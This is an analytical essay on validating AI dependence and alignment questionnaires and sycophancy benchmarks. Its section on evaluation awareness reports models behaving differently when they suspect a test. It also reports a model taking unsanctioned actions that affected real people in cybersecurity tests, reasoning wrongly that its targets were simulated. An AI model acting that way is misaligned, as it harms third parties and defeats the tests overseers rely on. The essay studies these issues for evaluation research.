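In the Fornell-Larcker comparison, researchers square the factor loadings of each construct's items and average the squares to get the average variance extracted (AVE). Two constructs pass if the correlation between them is below the square root of each one's AVE. For example, loadings of .8, .7 and .6 give an AVE of about .50, whose square root is about .70, so the construct could pass if its correlation with another were .65 but not if it were .75. Withdrawal symptoms and negative impact failed this test in the Conversational AI Dependence Scale.

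The comparison favours narrow scales. If a scale consists of four rewordings of one question, all four might load at .95. The scale could then pass as distinct from a construct with which it correlates at .90, provided the other scale is equally repetitive. A scale that covers its subject more broadly will have lower loadings and fail more easily.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt introduced in 2015, uses the correlations between single items:

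HTMT = r̄₁₂ / √(r̄₁₁ × r̄₂₂)

In this formula, r̄₁₂ is the average correlation between items from different scales, and r̄₁₁ and r̄₂₂ are the average correlations between items within each scale. If these averages are .42, .60 and .50, HTMT is .42 / √(.60 × .50), or about .77. With standardized items, correcting the correlation between total scores with Cronbach's alpha gives the same number, so HTMT has the same weakness when both scales share a source of error.

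Many researchers treat constructs as distinct if HTMT is below .85, and some accept .90. These cutoffs are conventions. Two constructs share 71% of their variance at .84 and 74% at .86, which is too small a difference to turn two constructs into one, and sampling error can easily move an estimate by that much. The right standard depends on the purpose. Two problems that need different treatments may be worth separating even at .90, while a clinic deciding whether to add another questionnaire might find .75 too much overlap.

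### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

If people answer both scales in one sitting, none of these calculations can separate what the people are like from how they answer questionnaires. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and setting out all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one, with reliabilities in brackets:

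| | AI dependence (self) | Smartphone problem (self) | AI dependence (friend) | Smartphone problem (friend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dependence, self-report | (.88) | | | |
| Smartphone problem, self-report | .65 | (.85) | | |
| AI dependence, friend's rating | .40 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Smartphone problem, friend's rating | .22 | .42 | .58 | (.78) |

The .40 and .42 are correlations between different measures of the same trait. They should be well above zero and higher than the .20 and .22, where both the trait and the method differ, and they are. But they should also be higher than the .65 and .58, where one person rated two different traits. They are lower, which means the scores depend heavily on who does the rating.

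The self-reports alone give a corrected correlation of .65 / √(.88 × .85), or .75. Using only correlations between methods gives √(.20 × .22) / √(.40 × .42), or about .51, so the traits are more distinct than the self-reports suggested.

The matrix helps only if the methods have different errors. If a friend knows about someone's chatbot use only from what that person says, the friend's report will repeat some of the bias in the person's own report. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons don't produce a single summary figure, and they take more work than a questionnaire. None of the validations below includes such a matrix.

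### Easy contrasts and close rivals

A new scale can pass any of these tests if researchers compare it only with things it was unlikely to resemble. Three recent validations differ in how well they avoided this problem.

The newest of the three scales is the 13-item Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (October 2026) present in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. It measures whether people feel that a system understands what matters to them ("value understanding") and acts accordingly ("value manifestation"). *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, May 2026) presents a 20-item inventory of emotional bonds with chatbots, based on interviews with 52 users. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) measures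 critical thinking in AI use with 13 items about verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on its effects.

| Scale | An easy contrast | Closest concept measured | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Liking for technology (HTMT of .15 and .19) | System's reliability and competence (HTMT up to .76) | Shared understanding and companion alignment, not measured |
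| Affective bonding | Daily time with the AI (r = .27) | Attachment anxiety toward AI (r = .54) | Machine companionship and another AI attachment scale, not measured |
| Critical thinking in AI use | AI dependency (r = −.01 and .19) | General critical thinking disposition (r = .70) | The same general scale, measured but not tested for distinctness |

In a sample of 225 people, the value alignment scale stayed below the .85 cutoff in every comparison. The comparison with liking for technology was almost certain to pass because that liking describes the person, not the system. Hegemann and colleagues name a scale of shared understanding with AI as more closely related, but they didn't give it to participants. Three of their eight understanding items come from that scale, so scores on the two would correlate partly because they share questions.

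Competence is also a serious rival explanation for the scores. People could agree that "the outcome mismatched what I had aimed for" because a system has different priorities or because it made a mistake. To test the scale, the researchers showed some people a travel agent that planned a budget trip to London, England, and others one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Scores for value manifestation were almost one standard deviation lower for the second agent. But picking the wrong city is a failure of competence, so the lower scores may reflect the agent's competence rather than its values.

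A better test would compare a competent agent that has the wrong priorities with a clumsy one that has the right ones. The paper opens with a suitable case, in which an assistant correctly applies a professor's rules and refuses a student an extension that the professor would have granted. If this lowered alignment scores but not ratings of competence, the scale would have much better support. (All five manifestation items are negative and all eight understanding items are positive, so wording may also help to separate the scale's two parts, as it may with trust and distrust.)

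In a harder comparison, scores on the bonding inventory correlated .54 with attachment anxiety toward AI and −.38 with attachment avoidance. Correcting for unreliability with the published alphas gives .60 and −.47, so the inventory seems to measure more than attachment among these users.

However, Chen and colleagues calculated these correlations only for the 474 people who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member. They left out 199 people who saw it as a tool or assistant, most of whom scored much lower. A narrow range of scores lowers correlations, and judging from the published group means, the inventory's scores vary about twice as much in the full sample. If the same linear relationship with attachment anxiety holds across the full sample, the correlation there would be about .79 even before correction for unreliability. The distinction may therefore matter among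 people who have bonds with AI but largely disappear when the sample also includes people who don't.

The subscales' names are also a poor guide to how strongly they correlate. Attachment anxiety correlated more strongly with the inventory's romantic intimacy subscale (.53) than with its separation anxiety subscale (.39). This makes sense given that one attachment anxiety item reads, "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me".

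In the critical thinking study, Lau and colleagues applied the Fornell-Larcker comparison to AI dependency, attitudes toward AI, attachment to AI and social desirability (the tendency to present oneself favourably). None of these correlated above .28 with the new scale, so all four passed easily. The most similar existing measure is an established scale of general critical thinking disposition, which the researchers drew on when writing the new items. For example, they adapted an item about checking whether a source is credible into one about checking the sources of AI-generated information.

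The two scales correlated at .70, which the researchers count as convergent evidence, but they didn't test whether the scales are distinct. The Fornell-Larcker comparison requires the square root of a scale's average variance extracted to exceed its correlation with the other scale. The published loadings of the new scale's three parts on its overall factor (.73, .66 and .68) give a square root of about .69, so the pair would narrowly fail. Correcting for error in the general scale raises the correlation to about .75, which fails this comparison more clearly but is still below the common .85 cutoff.

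I think .75 is good evidence that the new scale measures critical thinking, but also a reason to ask what the reference to AI adds. In the last study, 191 people judged whether 12 statements in a chatbot interface were true, and scores on the new scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. The general scale might have predicted accuracy just as well, but these participants didn't answer it.

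### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Two concepts can differ because they are different kinds of thing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour such as accepting a recommendation. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

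Suppose two people each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are correct:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both rely on the AI equally often, and they might well give it the same trust rating. But the first person accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rate, while the second mostly tells them apart.

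Even these counts can mislead because people sometimes agree with the AI before they see its advice. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which 10 of the 22 studies use, classifies any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance. That includes cases where the person had already made the same mistake alone. Another 10 studies ask people to answer first and then look only at cases where the AI disagrees:

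| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Researchers use these cases to calculate how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should (relative AI reliance) and how often they keep their own when they should (relative self-reliance). The remaining two studies also classify cases of agreement and assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

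A questionnaire about trust can't replace these counts, because people also rely on AI for other reasons, such as saving time. Even when a question is about behaviour, such as how often people follow the AI's advice, the answers reflect what they remember or how they see themselves. And to report accurately how often they accepted wrong advice, people would need to know which advice was wrong.

Behavioural evidence also has limits. It shows what a person did but not why, so researchers who want to know whether trust caused the reliance must also measure trust. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may change how they use it, since the review lists making people think before they accept a recommendation as one way to improve appropriate reliance. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, who may rely on AI differently from professionals.

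These measures also need a known right answer. Researchers could count how often D116 followed a chatbot's advice, but if the advice was about whether to leave a relationship, they would usually have no agreed answer against which to judge whether that reliance was appropriate.

### Academic overreliance and AI dependence

The Academic AI Overreliance Scale uses the language of reliance but consists of self-reports. In *Academic AI overreliance scale*, Oleas, Rodas and Alarcón Rubio (2026) define overreliance as a persistent tendency to delegate thinking and the management of one's own learning to AI. They tested the scale on two samples of 437 health sciences students at a private university in Ecuador. Students rated statements from "never happens to me" to "always happens to me", and nobody checked whether the AI's output deserved the students' reliance.

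Oleas and colleagues write that this overreliance is "theoretically and empirically distinct" from addiction-like dependency. The theoretical distinction is reasonable, because their items concern studying, and a student can delegate an essay without any compulsion. But their data do not support the claim of an empirical distinction. They gave students no other scale, so they could not examine discriminant validity, as they state in their limitations section.

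The scale may also overlap with existing dependence scales. One of its two factors, "emotional-dysregulated reliance", includes discomfort when AI is unavailable, the only subject shared by all four dependence scales in the previous section. Giving students both this scale and the Generative AI Dependency Scale would test the overlap directly.

It isn't even clear that the scale's own two factors are distinct. The other factor is "cognitive reliance", and the evidence on the pair depends on the method:

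| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fornell-Larcker comparison | Correlation of .87, against square roots of AVE of .73 and .81 | Fail |
| HTMT | .815, against a cutoff of .85 | Pass |
| Model that lets items load on both factors | Correlation of .64 | No fixed cutoff |

The correlation of .87 between the factors comes from a model in which each item may load on only one factor. If an item about delegating work also reflects distress, the model can only account for this by raising the correlation. Letting items load on both factors lowers it to .64, but partly because the items' loadings now account for some of the overlap. The researchers also tried a model with one general factor and two specific ones, and found that little of the emotional factor remained after accounting for the general factor. I think the two factors are too close to support separate conclusions about individual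 students, although they may be useful for describing what students report.

### AI dependence and older concepts

None of these four scale studies reports a comparison between AI dependence and problematic internet use, problematic smartphone use, anxiety or depression, so they do not directly test whether dependence is a new concept. In Lau and colleagues' second validation sample, people who reported more critical thinking about AI were slightly more dependent on it, so dependence is not simply the opposite of critical thinking.

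Problematic smartphone use is the existing concept most similar to AI dependence, especially when AI dependence scales borrow their items from smartphone scales. If the two correlated as strongly as in the invented example at the start of this section, researchers would need to show that people can have one problem without the other. An example would be someone who can't write an email without a chatbot but leaves their phone in a drawer all weekend.

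Anxious people may turn to chatbots for relief, so a substantial correlation between anxiety and dependence on AI wouldn't show that the two are the same thing. The greater risk is that items about feeling anxious without AI measure a general tendency to become anxious. Researchers could ask the same people how they would feel without email or a car. If these answers predicted anxiety and depression just as accurately as the answers about AI did, the AI items would probably be measuring general distress.

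Researchers often try to settle such questions by showing that a new scale improves predictions made with an old one. Random measurement error makes this easier than it should be. Suppose that, in the invented example, the smartphone scale correlates .45 with missed deadlines and the AI dependence scale correlates .40. The smartphone scale alone explains 20.3% of the variation in missed deadlines, and adding the AI scale raises this to 22.6%. Correcting for unreliability in both scales shrinks the gain to about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the apparent gain came from the smartphone scale's imprecision, and a longer smartphone questionnaire might have improved the prediction about as much.

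The bonding inventory explained another 10% of the variation in how much users felt the AI improved their lives, after accounting for attachment, use and the AI's perceived emotional abilities. But the attachment avoidance measure had only three items and an alpha of .74, so part of that 10% may be avoidance that those items missed.

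## Judging benchmarks of AI behaviour

Questionnaires about dependence or trust describe people, while benchmarks describe how AI models behave. A benchmark called "sycophancy" can fail in most of the ways that a questionnaire called "dependence" can. It also has problems of its own, because there are few independent models to compare and some models can detect when they are being tested.

### From a definition to a score

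Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure social sycophancy, which they define as excessively preserving a user's face. Comforting someone after a funeral also preserves face, so the benchmark needs a criterion for when support is excessive.

The next step is to choose prompts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe four sets:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice
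- 2,000 posts by people whom a Reddit forum judged to be at fault in a conflict
- 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption the model could challenge
- 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from each party's side

People who describe a quarrel on Reddit may differ from people who take one to a chatbot. Because the posts are public, a model's training data may also include the forum's verdict.

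For most of the benchmark's prompts, GPT-4o scores each reply by labelling it yes or no for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The validation label can count warmth as sycophancy. Three annotators checked 150 examples of each label, and they were students and researchers who knew the project. The paired posts need no such judge, because the model only has to output a verdict on whether the writer was at fault. It counts as sycophantic if it absolves both sides. This is the best-designed part of the benchmark, because telling both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is hard to defend.

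The benchmark addresses "excessively" only at this step, by comparing the model's replies with replies that people wrote to the same prompts. If a model validates 70% of users and people validate 20%, the model is more validating. But Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as correct, so the gap doesn't establish which rate is closer to what users need.

In the last step, Yang and colleagues combine the scores by averaging four rates, two of which are for validation. They leave out the moral verdicts. A developer who cut validation by 20 points on both sets of prompts would lower the average by 10 points, while cutting the acceptance of framing by 20 points would lower it by 5. Stopping a model from absolving both sides of a quarrel would not change the average.

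### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers take care over these steps. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out most of these. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522, kept 445, and recorded how each paper defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the replies and justified its claims.

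The paper also found that 61% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, so a single score can hide a weakness in one of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many. One passage gives 27%, while another gives 12.3% that relied on it entirely and a further 27% that relied on it in part. Only 17.1% sampled any of their prompts at random.

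Just 16% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If two models give sycophantic replies to 50% and 54% of 500 prompts, for example, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, assuming the replies are independent. The ranking could easily reverse with another 500 prompts.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately
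- measure only that phenomenon, for example by controlling for a model's ability to follow a required format
- choose prompts that represent the whole task
- state the limits of any reused data
- check whether models have seen the prompts in training
- report uncertainty and compare models with statistical tests
- analyse the errors that models make
- explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the phenomenon

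The review's coding was only moderately consistent. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on an adjusted kappa. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and only about 36 of the 445 it includes concern alignment. Still, an error of a few percentage points wouldn't change the main finding. Only about half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. For a concept as disputed as sycophancy, that comparison is probably the most useful check.

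### Factor analysis with models as the cases

In a factor analysis of a questionnaire, each row of the data is a person and each column is an item. Researchers can analyse benchmarks in the same way, with models as the rows and benchmarks as the columns. If mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with history benchmarks, that is evidence for a separate mathematical ability. If all the benchmarks correlate with each other to a similar degree, the data support only a general tendency to score well.

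*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, describes two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, but the fit was poor (CFI of .70). Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", that accounted for 66% of the variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything.

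To test this, Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. The proposed "structured capabilities" model adds one equation to the usual factor model:

f = w log n + u

x = Λf + e

Here n is the number of parameters in an AI model, w is how strongly size affects each capability, and u is whatever else affects that capability. As before, x is the list of scores, f the factors, Λ the loadings and e the error. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow an S-shaped relationship between each capability and the original scores, since accuracy can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%.

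An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the structured version, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. The split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when the analysis used the transformed scores without information about size. The S-shaped curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed the structure little. Kearns instead concludes that accounting for size reveals the dominant factor to be illusory. The new factors are still related to size, which explains 55% of the variation in one of them, compared with 47% for the old dominant factor.

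Kearns also used the factors to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components. The difference was not significant (p = .637), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it. The published test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about .18, which is still weak evidence that the factors predict better.

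The leaderboard's 4,395 models provide less information than the sample size suggests, because they share only 64 architectures and many are variants of the same few originals. If the models fell into 64 equal groups and half of the variation in scores lay between groups, they would estimate an average about as precisely as 125 independent models. Ilić and Gignac removed apparent duplicates for this reason, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Kearns adds that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes so fast that a factor found one year may not appear the next.

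None of the 19 tasks concerned safety. The samples for sycophancy are far smaller. ELEPHANT tested 11 models, and with a sample of that size, a correlation of .50 between two scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.14 to .85.

### Safetywashing

Researchers can check whether a safety score measures something other than general capability without doing a full factor analysis. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test this across many safety benchmarks. Its title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

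Researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation (71% here). They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark. Higher safety scores always meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
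|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |

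The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at .675 on average, and the first three safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least that strongly. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model. Two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at .96 and .20, so a benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it had this problem.

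Ren and colleagues count sycophancy among the benchmarks with low correlations with capability because more capable models scored worse on it. That makes sense if the worry is that companies will pass off capability as safety. For discriminant validity, however, only the strength of the correlation matters, and −.67 is as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Weak models may appear less sycophantic because they can't work out which answer the user would prefer.

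A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine will repeat fewer medical myths, which makes its users safer. Ren and colleagues' argument is about where safety researchers should put their effort, and it can be right even though some safety improvements come from capability gains alone. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too.

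The small sample is another weakness. Ren and colleagues treat correlations under .40 as low, but with 26 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .33 runs from about −.1 to .6. It would be wider if some of the models were related.

Later results on sycophancy conflict. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which introduced SYCON Bench, found that larger models within a family gave in less over several turns, with reductions of up to 81.4%. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counted only cases where a model had first answered correctly, and found that models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages they were better at. It compared only six languages. Whether capability makes models more or less sycophantic seems to depend on the test.

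### Whether sycophancy tests agree

The best-known sign that sycophancy benchmarks disagree involves Google's Gemini. Ye and colleagues point out that it was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. In Yu and Rau's more recent test of ten models on conflicts at work and in private life, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. This evidence is only anecdotal, because the tests compared different sets of models and Gemini changes between versions.

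*Syco-bench* gives each model four tests of sycophancy: whether it sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the four tests were generally only weakly related. The benchmark's developer suggests that the tests may capture independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some may not measure it well.

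Yang and colleagues provide better evidence because they followed the same models through training. They used SycEval, ELEPHANT and a test by Perez and colleagues that counts how often a model agrees with the user's opinions. The first three rows show the change, in percentage points, from the base model (trained mainly to predict text) to the version trained on example requests and replies. The last three show the change from that version to the finished model.

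| Stage | Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-tuned | SycEval | −12.5 | −17.9 | −8.1 |
| | Opinions | +20.4 | +8.0 | +12.7 |
| | ELEPHANT | +35.4 | +31.0 | +27.0 |
| Instruction-tuned to final | SycEval | −10.8 | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| | Opinions | −0.1 | +13.9 | +8.7 |
| | ELEPHANT | −2.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

In the first stage, SycEval scores moved in the opposite direction from scores on the other two tests in all three families. This would be very odd if the tests measured one attribute. But base models are poor at conversation and some of their replies were malformed, so their scores may not mean much. SmolLM3 also had an intermediate stage of training, after which its SycEval score was only 24.5%. The score fell overall, despite a large rise to 53.4% during instruction tuning.

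The second stage is a fairer comparison, and the tests agree better there. Scores on all three tests rose for OLMo 3, and none rose for SmolLM3. The tests disagreed on Tülu 3, which became more likely to echo opinions but less likely to abandon a correct answer. Final scores on the opinion test were 92% to 94%, which left little room for further increases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found this kind of bunching among top models, called saturation, to be high or very high in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

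Interventions inside the models give mixed results too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that researchers can raise or lower agreement and praise independently. Yang and colleagues, however, used the opinion test to derive a direction in each model's internal activity, then strengthened it while the model answered 20 open-ended prompts about misguided beliefs. Sycophancy, rated out of 100 by a language model, rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed in OLMo 3. Echoing opinions and endorsing mistaken beliefs therefore seem to have something in common in at least two of the models.

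Some of the disagreement between tests comes from scoring rules. SycEval's rebuttals become more elaborate and eventually include a citation, and a model that changes its answer after seeing a citation may be responding to what looks like evidence. *BASIL* (2025) makes this objection to tests that count changed answers. Counting only changes from right to wrong helps, but it favours models that rarely change their answers. A model that accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 40% of incorrect ones would look more sycophantic than one that accepts 10% of both, even though the second rejects most correct suggestions. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

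Sycophancy benchmarks could show low agreement because they are unreliable, even if sycophancy is a single attribute. If two tests each had a reliability of .50 across models, a true correlation of .80 would appear as .40. Developers could check a benchmark's reliability by splitting its prompts in half and seeing whether both halves rank the models alike. If they do, and different benchmarks still disagree, "sycophancy" is better treated as a heading for several behaviours, like an entry in a list of harms, than as a single attribute that models have to different degrees.

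A company that says it has reduced sycophancy would then need to say which kind. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but according to Ye and colleagues the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Researchers would need to be equally specific. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 were about models that give in on verifiable facts, and only one was about implicit flattery of a user's abilities. A remedy that worked in most of these studies might not stop a chatbot from praising a hopeless business plan.

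### When a model suspects a test

All of these scores are meant to predict how a model behaves outside tests, and that inference fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

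Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10% of the conversations it suspects are tests and 40% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of benchmark conversations and 5% of ordinary ones, the benchmark will record flattery in about 11% of conversations, while users will encounter it in about 39%. But if suspicion doesn't affect the chatbot's behaviour, the two rates will be the same. AISI's 96% figure is therefore a reason for concern, but it isn't enough to work out how wrong a benchmark is, and it doesn't come from a sycophancy test.

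Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to what is needed. It uses evidence from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

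In nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

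A benchmark can also misrepresent ordinary use even when the model has not detected that it is being tested. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more sycophantic when a user gives feedback in conversation than when the same kind of exchange is set up as an evaluation task. ELEPHANT requires a one-word verdict on a quarrel, which looks much more like a task than a conversation.

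Researchers could separate these effects by writing several versions of the same request for advice, some with obvious signs of a test and some closely based on real chats that users had agreed to share. If flattery rose as the signs of a test disappeared, the benchmark's scores would be too low. Researchers could also test the prediction directly by comparing a model's score with how often it flatters consenting users in ordinary conversations.

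## Testing whether a category predicts harm

A benchmark can correctly predict that a chatbot will flatter its users, but researchers have to measure what happens to those users to learn whether flattery harms them. Questionnaires and coding schemes need the same test. A label such as "dependent" predicts harm only if the people it describes tend to fare worse later than others.

Claims about harm differ in strength, and stronger claims need more data. For AI dependence and psychological distress, the possible claims are:

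| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Dependent users are more distressed | Dependence and distress, measured once in the same people |
| Dependence predicts later distress | Dependence at the start, and distress both at the start and later |
| Dependence predicts distress better than simple measures do | The same, plus hours of use, preferably from logs |
| Dependence causes distress | An experiment that changes dependence in a random half of users and measures everyone's distress afterwards |

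Most published findings support only the first claim. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, for example, medical students' dependence scores correlated at .34 with anxiety, .32 with depression and .28 with stress. These correlations could arise because dependence makes students anxious, because anxious students turn to AI, or because a heavy workload leads to both.

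The outcome also has to be measured separately from the category. If dependence and disempowerment are rated from the same conversation, the ratings can't show that harm followed. Course grades, missed shifts or, for psychosis, hospital records would be better outcomes. A second questionnaire some months later is a compromise, since people bring the same answering habits to both questionnaires.

### Added prediction beyond hours of use

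To test whether a dependence score adds anything, researchers fit two regressions to the same people and compare them:

Y₂ = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂H + e

Y₂ = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂H + b₃D + e

Y₁ is distress at the start, Y₂ is distress later, H is hours of use, and D is the dependence score. The test is how much more of the variation in later distress the second regression explains than the first.

Suppose D correlates at .30 with later distress, and so explains 9% of its variation on its own. D also correlates at .35 with starting distress and at .50 with hours. If starting distress correlates at .60 with later distress, and hours correlate at .20 with distress at both times, the first regression, which uses starting distress and hours, explains 36.7% of the variation. The second, which adds D, explains 37.1%. D adds only 0.4 percentage points because distressed people tend to stay distressed, and starting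 distress and hours already account for most of what D predicts. A gain that small could easily be chance, so researchers should also check whether the second regression makes smaller errors for people whose data they didn't use to fit it.

Few studies have the data for this comparison. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, lists among its limitations a lack of data on general AI use, functional impairment and logged behaviour.

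Total hours of use may also be too weak a baseline. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults that linked using AI for emotional support to more depression and anxiety, and using it for learning to less. Adding the two kinds of use together would hide both associations. A dependence score should therefore have to predict harm better than hours of use counted separately for each purpose.

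### Distress and later AI dependence

The best-known longitudinal study is Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), *AI Technology panic*. They gave questionnaires to 5,057 Chinese adolescents in spring 2022 and analysed the 3,843 who also answered that autumn. They measured AI dependence with five items, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", adapted from smartphone addiction scales.

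The study used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each autumn score from both spring scores. The path from depression to dependence shows whether adolescents who were more depressed in spring had become more dependent by autumn than their spring dependence alone would suggest.

| Spring score | Autumn score | Standardized path |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | .104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | .078 |
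| AI dependence | Depression | .018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | .018 (not significant) |

Distress predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Even the significant effects are modest, since a path of .104 adds at most about 1% to the explained variation in dependence. The non-significant paths don't rule out harm. Judging from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the path from dependence to depression runs from about −.01 to .04, which overlaps the .03 to .07 range that Huang and colleagues' guidelines count as a small effect.

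One study of adolescents concluded that panic over AI dependence is currently unnecessary. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because ChatGPT didn't exist during the first wave of the study and its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri. The published definition does name ChatGPT, so either its wording or the reported dates must be slightly wrong. The study also reported that the share of dependent adolescents rose from 17% to 24%, but it counted anyone who averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). Someone who chose 2 for four items and 3 for the fifth would qualify.

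### Why distress might predict dependence more than the reverse

One explanation is that distressed people use AI to feel better. Depressed and anxious adolescents in the study later reported more use of AI to escape from problems and to avoid being alone, and adolescents with these motives later scored higher on dependence. Using AI for entertainment or information did not help explain the link between distress and dependence. However, escape and avoiding being alone explain only a small part of it. The effect of depression on dependence through escape was .008, compared with a total effect of .104.

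A long gap between questionnaires could also hide an effect. If an evening of heavy chatbot use lowered someone's mood for two days, a second questionnaire six months later would miss it. Huang and colleagues suggest that such effects may fade.

The wording of the items is another possibility, since items about feeling anxious without AI may partly measure general anxiety.

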